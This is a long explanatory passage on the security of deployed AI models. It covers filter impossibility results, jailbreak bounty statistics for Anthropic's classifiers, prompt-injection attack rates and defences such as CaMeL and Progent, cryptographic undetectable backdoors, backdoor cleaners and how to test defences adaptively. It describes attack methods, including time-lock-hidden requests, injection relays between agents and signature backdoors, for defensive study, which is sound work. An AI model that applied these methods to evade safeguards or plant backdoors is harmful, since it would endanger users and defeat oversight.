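Firms want a filter that costs much less to run than the main model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can catch every harmful prompt.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can seal quickly but that takes a long computation to open. A standard construction requires squaring a number many times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number at each step. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't speed up the work. Suppose a filter can run for one second on each prompt and the model for ten. An attacker seals a harmful request in a puzzle that takes five seconds to open, then hides the puzzle in the random variation found in innocent prompts. The model has time to open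 the puzzle, but the filter doesn't, and it can't detect that the prompt contains one.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it.
- Time-lock puzzles are secure, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle.
- The model opens the puzzle and follows what it finds.

The last assumption is the hardest to apply to real products. The theorem establishes that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues concede that theirs is contrived, but they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Even so, the theorem doesn't predict how often a filter will fail on an ordinary model, and the results of Nasr and colleagues are better evidence about that.

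A firm could avoid the first assumption by using a guard as capable as the main model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model instead of using the guard for everything. The firm might keep both because it fully trusts neither and prefers two checks to one. But it would pay roughly twice as much, and a single text may fool both models.

They prove a similar limit for filters on outputs, even filters that run longer than the model. This limit applies when harm is hard to recognise, as in a complex business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect. Filtering the output is simple when harm is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups for protecting secrets in a model's instructions, using an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model eventually leaked.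 When ordinary program code checked the replies, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The firm in the example could use such a check for passwords and account numbers, but code can't recognise bad medical advice in the same way.

### What the provider's classifiers add

The provider can escape one of the theorem's assumptions, because its filters can look inside the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity as it writes each token. This costs almost nothing because the model has already done the computation. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

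z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The classifier reads the reply together with the request. Anthropic's previous system judged replies on their own, so attackers could get the model to disguise harmful content so that only someone who had seen the request could understand it.

Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that would extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of these questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

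| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to the previous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
| Classifier that reads whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% |

Attackers found one such vulnerability in the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and the system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. It clearly costs less, but it is less certain to be more robust. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with a 12% chance of no more than one. The data show no detectable difference in robustness between the newest system and the two-classifier version. Experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find jailbreaks that worked against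 the two-classifier version on all the questions.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that a newer Anthropic classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That technique had prompted US export controls on the models. The figure applies only to that technique and doesn't measure resistance to new ones.

These tests concern a few extreme dangers. A firm worried about its customers' records needs evidence about prompt injection. Training has made the best models much harder to attack this way. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 simulated tasks, with Google's external protections switched off. When a weaker Gemini model ran the attack, Argon resisted in every task for 150 queries. When another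 copy of Argon ran it, Argon resisted in 87% of tasks, and in 66% when the attacker had up to 320 queries. Three leading open-weight models resisted only 1% of the time at that limit. The attacks tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model might resist more often if the action looked dangerous.

The number of attempts matters as much as the attacker's skill. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A firm whose assistant reads every email it receives should plan more for the hundred-attempt rate than for the single-attempt rate.

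### Limiting what planted text can trigger

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text. Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, with no boundary between them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never have an equally good fix, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

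CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, puts the security boundary outside the model. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Anna a summary of yesterday's meeting notes.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the summary to Anna.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks the firm's rules before every action.

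If the notes contain a planted instruction to email them to an outsider, the planning model never reads it, and the program has no step that would carry it out. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the design treats the language model as a black box, so an API customer can use it.

Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection succeeded under CaMeL's own assumptions about the attacker. But the planted text can still make the summary misleading, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent, and its developers demonstrated ways for private information to leak indirectly. CaMeL also doesn't defend against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's instructions as trusted.

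The guarantee can fail when several assistants work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each assistant its own CaMeL protection. One assistant read a planted instruction as data, then included it in a message to another, which treated the message as a trusted request and followed the instruction. Their remedy sends data between assistants through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection and never with the remedy. On a set of industrial tasks, separate protection lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The remedy lowered it by a few more points.

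Nearly all these figures come from fixed attacks, which had also made the 12 earlier defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues therefore attacked Progent, which checks every action against a list of permissions, with an injection designed to get around it. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive injection did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they used one small model and one handwritten attack, and they suspect that disguising the instruction also made the assistant less likely to follow it. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27%.

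Progent also relies on a language model to write the permissions. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and the permissions that 14 of them wrote for Progent let attacks through. CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of trials. Nakayama's alternative takes its rules from the tool descriptions. It fixes the list of actions before the assistant reads any outside text, and allows an action only if the user's request states whom or what it affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the assistants completed only 29.0% of their tasks under attack, compared with 27.2% with CaMeL. This rule would block a request to pay an attached invoice, because the amount is in the invoice and not in the request.

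When SC World published *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, none of the mainstream products for building such assistants had adopted CaMeL. The article also describes a simpler precaution, the Agents Rule of Two, which says an assistant should do at most two of three things: read untrusted text, access sensitive data, and take actions that affect the outside world. The firm's email assistant does all three. The firm could let it draft replies and have an employee send them, but an employee who approves hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them closely.

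## Supplied models that may contain a backdoor

The defences so far assume that the model's supplier is honest. But the supplier, or someone who tampered with the training data, may have built a hidden weakness, called a backdoor, into the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that the model puts in a different class.

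So x′ is an adversarial example that the key holder can always make. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could then sell applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank's model approves the loan.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, this guarantee can hold only against testers who can just query the model (black-box), or also against testers who have every weight and the training data (white-box).

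### Hiding a backdoor behind a digital signature

A supplier can build a simple backdoor from a checksum. The supplier divides the input values into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. The model checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all n results match the secret string, one reserved input value decides the model's answer. With n = 128, a given input has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of matching by accident, so a tester will practically never trigger the backdoor. The supplier can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one value per group.

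The checksum's weakness is that anyone who reads the network, or collects enough triggered inputs, can work out the secret. A digital signature solves this. It is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. For a model with two classes, the method works like this:

1. The supplier trains an ordinary model h and generates a secret key and a public key.
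2. The supplier treats each input as a long message w, a single bit y and a block of bits σ.
3. The delivered model checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and y. If so, it returns the class that y stands for. If not, it returns h's answer.
4. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder sets y to the class they want, signs w and y, and writes the signature into σ.

Suppose the signature has 512 bits, and the supplier stores each one in the lowest bit of a pixel value. Triggering the backdoor then changes at most 513 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture, each by one brightness step, which nobody would see.

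A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the delivered model and h disagree. Forging one is infeasible if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. Even someone who reads the weights can't find such an input, although they may notice that the model contains a signature check.

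### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that a tester can't detect even with access to the weights. One is for a network with a single hidden layer of cosine functions and random first-layer weights. The supplier uses the customer's data and the agreed training method, and tampers only with the random weights. Adding a secret key to an input then flips the sign of every hidden value, which flips the answer. To tell the tampered weights from untampered ones, a tester would have to solve a problem at least as hard as those behind much of post-quantum cryptography. The supplier risks exposing the key, however, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find it.

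The white-box proof covers few real models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A later method works for any neural network, including language models, but relies on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the research to deep networks, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) examines pre-trained image classifiers.

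### What a robustness test can miss

If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a supplier could add the signature backdoor to one of them and give every input a nearby adversarial example. PGD and Square Attack would still fail on every image, even if the tester had the weights. Good robustness test results are therefore evidence only about attackers who don't have a key.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. A customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

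Randomized smoothing prevents a backdoor from altering the answer if the trigger changes the input by less than the certified radius. But a supplier who expects smoothing can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The supplier can also make the model wrong on a chosen input and nearby inputs, so that smoothing certifies the wrong answer.

### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. To get the answer for an input x*, the customer queries the model at random points related to x* and computes the answer from the outputs.

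Suppose the true answer is a linear function of two inputs, 3 + 2a − b, and the customer wants the answer at x* = (0.1, 0.2). The correct value is 3.00, but the backdoored model returns 9.00.

1. The customer picks a random point, (0.46, 0.68), which is 0.6 away from x*. The model returns 3.24.
2. The customer picks a second random point in the same direction, (0.28, 0.44), which is 0.3 away. The model returns 3.12.
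3. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line. It fell by 0.12 between the two points, so it should fall by another 0.12 on the way to x*, which gives 3.00.
4. The customer repeats this in other random directions and takes the median. If the estimates are 3.00, 2.99, 7.40, 3.01 and 3.00, the median is 3.00, and the bad one does no harm.

For points x and x′ at distances r and r′, the estimate is (r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′). The customer chooses the distances so that each point on its own is uniformly random over all allowed inputs. The model must be accurate on nearly all such inputs, which the customer can check with a modest number of labelled examples. Both outputs are therefore usually accurate, wherever the supplier put the backdoor.

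The calculation magnifies small errors in the model's outputs. If the model had returned 3.25 and 3.11, the estimate would have been 2.97, so two errors of 0.01 would have become one of 0.03. More inputs make this worse, because random points in a high-dimensional space tend to lie near its edge, and two points in the same direction are then at almost the same distance from x*. To keep the final error below δ with n inputs, the basic proof requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) almost everywhere. The model's errors must therefore be 400 times smaller than δ for a loan form with 20 fields, and about 3 million times smaller for a 224 by 224 colour picture.

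The method covers only a few kinds of problem. Besides linear functions, Goldwasser and colleagues treat polynomials, for which errors grow even faster, and certain yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known set, and photographs and medical scans are not. For functions with no structure, removing a backdoor takes about as many examples as training a new model. A bank with a linear problem might find it simpler to train its own model.

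### Cleaning triggers out of pictures

Most published backdoors are much cruder than a hidden signature. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern, to a few per cent of the training pictures and often gives them the wrong label. The trained model then gives that label to any picture that contains the trigger. A customer can try to destroy triggers by cleaning every picture before it reaches the model.

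*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner that first uses a tagging model to list what a picture shows, such as "clock, church, tower". The cleaner then blurs the picture to break up any trigger, and an image generator redraws it, guided by the tags, the tagging model's internal features and the blurred version.

They compared it with five other cleaners on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, using five kinds of trigger. Without cleaning, the backdoored models classified 86.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, and the triggers worked 89.9% of the time.

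| Cleaner | Clean accuracy | Trigger works (average) | Trigger works (worst case) | Triggered pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad: shrinks and pads the picture | 77.8% | 20.3% | 85.3% | 58.5% |
| BDMAE: masks and refills suspicious areas | 80.7% | 35.7% | 98.4% | 44.8% |
| ZIP: blurs, then restores with a diffusion model | 81.3% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 78.8% |
| DataElixir: cleans only pictures it flags | 86.3% | 34.4% | 96.7% | 55.7% |
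| SampDetox: adds noise, most where it suspects a trigger, then denoises | 85.7% | 29.4% | 97.7% | 59.1% |
| SemPurify | 83.7% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 82.6% |

The averages don't show that DataElixir and SampDetox failed almost completely against faint noise blended over the whole picture. Both took 12 to 15 seconds per picture on an A100 GPU, compared with half a second for SemPurify.

TRIM, the method Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy present in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), is meant to change less of the picture. It divides the picture into regions and ignores the largest, which probably show the main object. It fills in each remaining region from its surroundings and queries the model again. If the label changes, TRIM marks that region as suspicious. After checking the regions, it fills in all the marked ones together. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this cut the triggers' average success rate from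 78.5% to 5.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.8%.

TRIM needs about 50 queries for a photograph, or 12 cents at Clarifai's old price. It needs fewer as it learns to recognise regions it has already checked. It is less effective against triggers that differ from picture to picture, which still worked 16.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. It can also miss a pair of triggers when either one is enough to fool the model, because removing one leaves the label unchanged. The main comparison used triggers of only 3 by 3 pixels, so it is weak evidence about patterns that cover a whole picture.

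Yu and colleagues found that a blended trigger worked 4.6% of the time after ZIP cleaned the picture, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 88.1% on similar photographs. They used different networks and trigger settings, so a customer can't assume either figure applies to their own model.

Both comparisons also used known triggers, not ones that a supplier had designed to survive these cleaners. The simplest signature backdoor would probably fail against any cleaner that redraws the whole picture, because changing a single signed bit invalidates the signature. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the backdoor survive some noise, and a supplier could try the same approach against cleaning.

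### What an auditor needs to see

A customer who can't rule out a backdoor might ask for an independent audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than queries, and distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words |
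| De facto white-box | Run any test on the model, including gradient attacks and fine-tuning, but not copy the weights |
| White-box | Run the same tests with full access to the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, code, documentation and internal test results |

Their main argument is that queries can reveal a failure but can't show that none exists, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with the weights can use stronger attacks, or fine-tune the model to see whether a harmful ability its makers tried to remove comes back. The auditor can also change the model's internal activity directly, which may expose a backdoor that is hard to find by changing inputs.

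Model owners worry that auditors could leak trade secrets, or weights that others might misuse. They may also fear that an audit will expose poor performance and make them legally liable. De facto white-box access is meant to reduce the risk of leaks. For example, auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and have the owner run them on the real one. This access must be designed carefully, since some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues also suggest having auditors work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do on site, and binding them with confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors.

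*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, and notes that queries test the system's actual behaviour, work for any kind of model and carry less risk than stronger access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box access. Backdoors are a strong case for more access, because the customer is looking for behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden from queries.

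Even full access to the weights would not expose the backdoor hidden in the random numbers used for training. To prevent it, the customer would have to supply those numbers, or help generate them, and get proof that the supplier used them in the agreed training. That is feasible when the customer is only renting computing power, but much harder when they are paying for the supplier's expertise and have no agreed training method to check against. The auditor also has to make sure the model they examined is the one answering the customer's queries. An enclave's attestation could help, provided nobody has stolen the key that signs it.

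## Testing a defence and judging a robustness claim

Tests can't rule out a backdoor that only a key holder can trigger, but they can show how well a defence resists other attackers if the tester attacks it as hard as a real attacker would. A defender with limited access can do most of this testing, and can use the same steps to judge robustness figures from a supplier or a research paper.

### Stating the claim and fixing the budgets

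Nobody can test the claim "our filter is robust", because no particular result would refute it. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask defenders to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Suya and colleagues' categories for queries, feedback and data supply much of that detail.

Suppose the online shop now cleans each photo before sending it to the vendor's classifier. It could claim that fewer than a third of banned products get through when a seller knows about the cleaner, sees the scores, sends up to 10,000 queries per photo and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. The shop might choose that query limit because 10,000 queries cost $24 at Clarifai's old price, and it thinks a seller would spend no more than that on one listing.

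The shop should fix these numbers before the first attack, or it may be tempted to stop at a query count where the defence still looks good. It also needs to report accuracy on ordinary photos, because a filter that refuses everything would pass any attack test.

### Six attacks, from easiest to hardest

The shop picks 100 photos of banned products that the filter catches when nobody has altered them, then works through these steps:

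1. Attack the undefended model. The shop runs Square Attack on the vendor's API without the cleaner. Against an ordinary model, this should succeed on nearly every photo. If it doesn't, either the attack is faulty or the vendor already has a defence, and later failures would be no evidence that the cleaner works.
2. Run the same score-based attack with the cleaner in place. The difference from step 1 is the first measure of what the cleaner adds.
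3. Run a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump. This exposes defences that protect only the scores.
4. Run transfer attacks from several surrogates, including an adversarially trained one. Each finished image takes a single query, so query limits and logs offer little protection. Carlini and colleagues advise using images that the surrogate gets wrong with high confidence, because these are more likely to transfer.
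5. Build an adaptive attack that targets this particular cleaner.
6. Repeat the tests on a stand-in model whose weights the attacker has.

Each query attack on the defended system costs at most $2,400 in API fees, so steps 2, 3 and 5 together cost up to $7,200. Step 1 would cost about $18 if the vendor's model is as easy to fool as an ordinary ResNet-50.

The shop should count a photo as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If two attacks each fool the filter on 30 photos, with no overlap, an attacker who tries both gets 60 through, but the average of the two success rates reflects only 30.

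### Why the adaptive attack is the hardest step

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all 13 defences they tested, which came from leading machine-learning conferences. Most gave no protection. Yet nearly all of their developers had run adaptive attacks, which almost nobody did in 2017. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

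Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the developers' own. They read each paper and its code, guessed which part of the defence blocked attacks, and aimed a plain gradient attack at that part. When an attack failed, they used the failure to make a better guess.

Testing a defence well depends largely on choosing what the attack maximises. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects odd-looking images. An attack that maximises the sum of a "wrong class" score and a "looks normal" score can reach a high total with an image that does very well on the first but so badly on the second that the detector rejects it. Tramèr and colleagues found several evaluations with this kind of flaw, where even a perfect search for the maximum could have failed to beat the defence.

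An adaptive attacker targeting the shop would run a copy of the cleaner inside the attack and average over any random choices it makes. If the service also distorted its scores, the attacker would first try to undo the distortion. If it kept a query log, the attacker would spread the queries out.

Testing has become more standardised since 2020. AutoAttack, the set of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, consists of two automatic versions of PGD, a third gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, variety and automatic checks that each attack has run for long enough. AutoAttack makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't replace step 5 because it runs the same attacks on every defence.

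New defences still fail when outsiders test them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a promising design and found very little robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues also insisted that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, which is no longer quite true. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 real defences and 24 simplified ones, and asked the agents to produce images that beat each defence. In the paper's final version, the strongest group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Those agents used models such as Claude Opus 4, which is now well over a year old.

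*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to write new attack algorithms for language models. One algorithm, developed entirely on other models, succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier automated attack succeeded 82% of the time. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known attacks. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should be tested against at least this kind of automated search. A defender without specialists could now ask an agent for a first adaptive attack, but *Claudini*'s algorithms use gradients, so the agent would need a stand-in model whose gradients it can compute.

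Some recent papers report their tests more openly. *RATION* (2026), on access control for AI agents, describes what its attacker knows and allows 200 runs per task. It also reports that it didn't adapt its attacks to the rival defences, so those defences may be weaker than they look in the comparison.

### Revealing the weights of a stand-in

The shop can't compute gradients through the vendor's model, but it can put its own cleaner in front of a public classifier and compute gradients through both. This is useful for three reasons.

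Running PGD against the cleaner and the stand-in tests the part that the shop controls, because the real system uses the same cleaner. If the attack succeeds easily, the cleaner's good results on the real system probably depended on the attacker not having the weights. That protection could disappear if the weights leak or someone identifies the vendor's public backbone.

The test also produces images that the shop can send to the real system. Each image that fools the system is a proven failure, even if the stand-in matches the hidden model poorly.

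Finally, the stand-in gives a rough estimate of how much an attacker would gain from having the hidden weights. Suppose Square Attack gets 20% of photos through the real system and 22% through the stand-in, while PGD gets 80% through the stand-in. The similar results for Square Attack make it plausible that PGD, with access to the real system's weights, would also get about 80% through. If Square Attack had instead reached 60% on the stand-in, the two models would differ too much to support this estimate.

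A failed attack on the stand-in is much weaker evidence, because the stand-in may be more robust than the hidden model. The shop should use more than one stand-in and choose those that most closely match what it knows about the vendor's model.

### Warning signs

These signs suggest that a test was too weak, whether the defender ran it or found it in a paper:

| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
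| The attack also fails on the undefended model | The attack is weak, like the annealing search against Dashed Line Defense |
| Accuracy stays up as ε grows | The attack gets stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The defence masks the gradient |
| Random noise fools the model on images where the attack failed | The attack searches badly |
| Doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate | The tester stopped too early |
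| The attacker doesn't know about the defence | Nobody has tried an adaptive attack |
| The tester used only the attack that the defence trained on | The defence may resist that attack and no other |

The second sign follows from a fixed limit. Every picture is within 0.5 of the same plain grey, so an attack at ε = 0.5 can make all pictures identical. With ten equally common classes, a reported accuracy above 10% at that size means the attack failed. Testing very large changes is therefore an easy check, even if no real attacker would make them.

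The third sign can also appear on single images when the averages look normal. A customer can check for it only on a stand-in, because the check requires a white-box attack.

When a defence uses randomness, the tester should also fix the random choices and attack again. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the reason, and the attack probably needs repair.

A defence can avoid every sign in the table and still be useless. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because it lists mistakes that people had made by 2019 and future mistakes may be different. A robustness claim is also easier to check if other people can run the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* found 211 papers with suitable defences and public code, but got the code to work for only 46. Outdated software and missing instructions caused most of the failures.

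### How much a limited test can show

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test rules out only rates above about 0.3%. In general, n failures and no successes rule out only rates above about 3/n.

An attacker with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A defence could therefore block all 1,000 attempts in a test and still be very likely to fail against a real attacker who makes the same number.

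Small rates add up quickly for the attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Real attempts are rarely independent. A 1% success rate could mean that every photo has a 1% chance on each try, or that one photo in 100 always gets through and the others never do. In the second case, 100 tries with the same randomly chosen photo still have only a 1% chance of success. Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 lie between these extremes. A defender who assumed independence would have extrapolated from the single-attempt rate to a 99% success rate after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%, apparently because some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

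The formula may also underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from each failure. Goodfellow points out that someone who finds one input that works can send it repeatedly. For example, a seller with one photo of a banned product that gets past the model can use it in a hundred listings.

The number of photos limits the precision of the result. If 22 of the shop's 100 photos get through, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 15% to 31%. Halving its width would take about four times as many photos and four times the API bill.

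Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who can steer the search may find one quickly.

A confidence interval on a robustness score accounts only for the random choice of test images. DiffPure's original score came from an attack with poor gradients, so testing on a million images would have narrowed the interval without correcting the score.

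### Which attacker should a defence face?

Researchers disagree about how strong the attacker in these tests should be. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much effort it takes to break.

The order of moves supports this view. Goodfellow notes that if the attacker has to move first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. The problem remains unsolved because when the defender moves first, as anyone who deploys a defence does, the attacker can study the defence and adapt. A result against a well-informed attacker also remains useful if the weights leak or computing gets cheaper.

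Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that research has moved away from what attackers do. They looked for adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found none. They also studied about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a security company's detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found decades-old tricks.

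Attackers also have less to work with against a real system than against a bare model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, the first of which block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries, and its verdict isn't immediate. In a 2021 contest to get past a hidden phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and relied only on its knowledge of phishing. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defenders should consider the resources each attack requires, including human effort, and that defences against poorly informed attackers are useful because such attackers are more common.

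### What a defence gains from a weaker attacker

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a defender can gain by planning for a limited attacker. This attacker can download public models and run any known transfer attack on them, but can't train a model or search by querying the target. Sitawarin and colleagues expect secret weights and query monitoring to deal with other attackers.

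PubDef trains the target on adversarial images made in advance with PGD on a few public models. The four used for CIFAR-10 are one ordinary model, two with different kinds of adversarial training, and one trained to cope with corrupted images. The researchers then tested the defence against 264 attacks, pairing each of 11 attack methods with each of 24 public models. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the most successful attack in the second row.

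| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| Best of 264 transfer attacks | 0.0% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| Square Attack, 1,000 queries | 0.2% | 67.3% | 8.8% |
| Square Attack, 1,000 queries, with noise added to each query | 66.2% | 78.9% | 79.8% |

PubDef loses almost no clean accuracy and does much better than adversarial training against the attacks it was designed for. It also generalises well beyond its training, which covered only four of the 264 combinations. But it needs added noise to withstand Square Attack, and Dashtbani and colleagues reduced the effect of that kind of noise by averaging repeated queries. An attacker who has the weights can use PGD to cut PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues say that PubDef is unsuitable for models on users' devices, and that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate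 to get around it.

The choice between these defences depends partly on how often attacks happen. Goodfellow suggests comparing accuracy over the expected mixture of clean and attacked inputs. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by c and raises accuracy under attack by g, it improves overall accuracy when attacks make up more than c/(c + g) of the inputs.

On ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 17.4 points and raised accuracy under transfer attacks by 36.2 points, so it reduces total errors only if attacks make up more than 32% of inputs. PubDef lost 1.8 points and gained 63.0, which lowers the threshold to 2.8%. If a mistake on an attacked input does 100 times as much harm as one on a clean input, the thresholds fall to about 0.5% for adversarial training and 0.03% for PubDef. Adversarial training may then be worth the lost accuracy even for a service that is rarely attacked,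 especially if the model's weights could leak.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Apruzzese and colleagues have good evidence about what attackers did in 2022, but less about what attackers would do if the simple tricks stopped working. Incident databases omit successful attacks that nobody notices. They concede in their slides that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

Attackers don't need gradients to find adversarial examples, as Square Attack shows. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that random trials could replace the gradient step in its attack. Lack of skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described a criminal AI agent built to run whole cyberattacks without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous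 Attacks* (2026). That agent didn't make adversarial examples, but researchers have already built agents that design attacks on models.

The usual tests against powerful attackers can also miss the attacks that matter in practice. Goodfellow calls adding a small change to a clean image a toy game for basic research, with little relevance to most practical security. A model could resist such changes and still miss a phishing page that looks nothing like its training data. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries.

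Three kinds of evidence would help to decide the matter:

- Records of real attacks. Vendors could search their logs for runs of similar queries, and check whether images that fooled their models also fool public models unusually often, which would point to transfer attacks. If such cases stayed rare even where attackers had much to gain, the case for planning around simpler attackers would be stronger.
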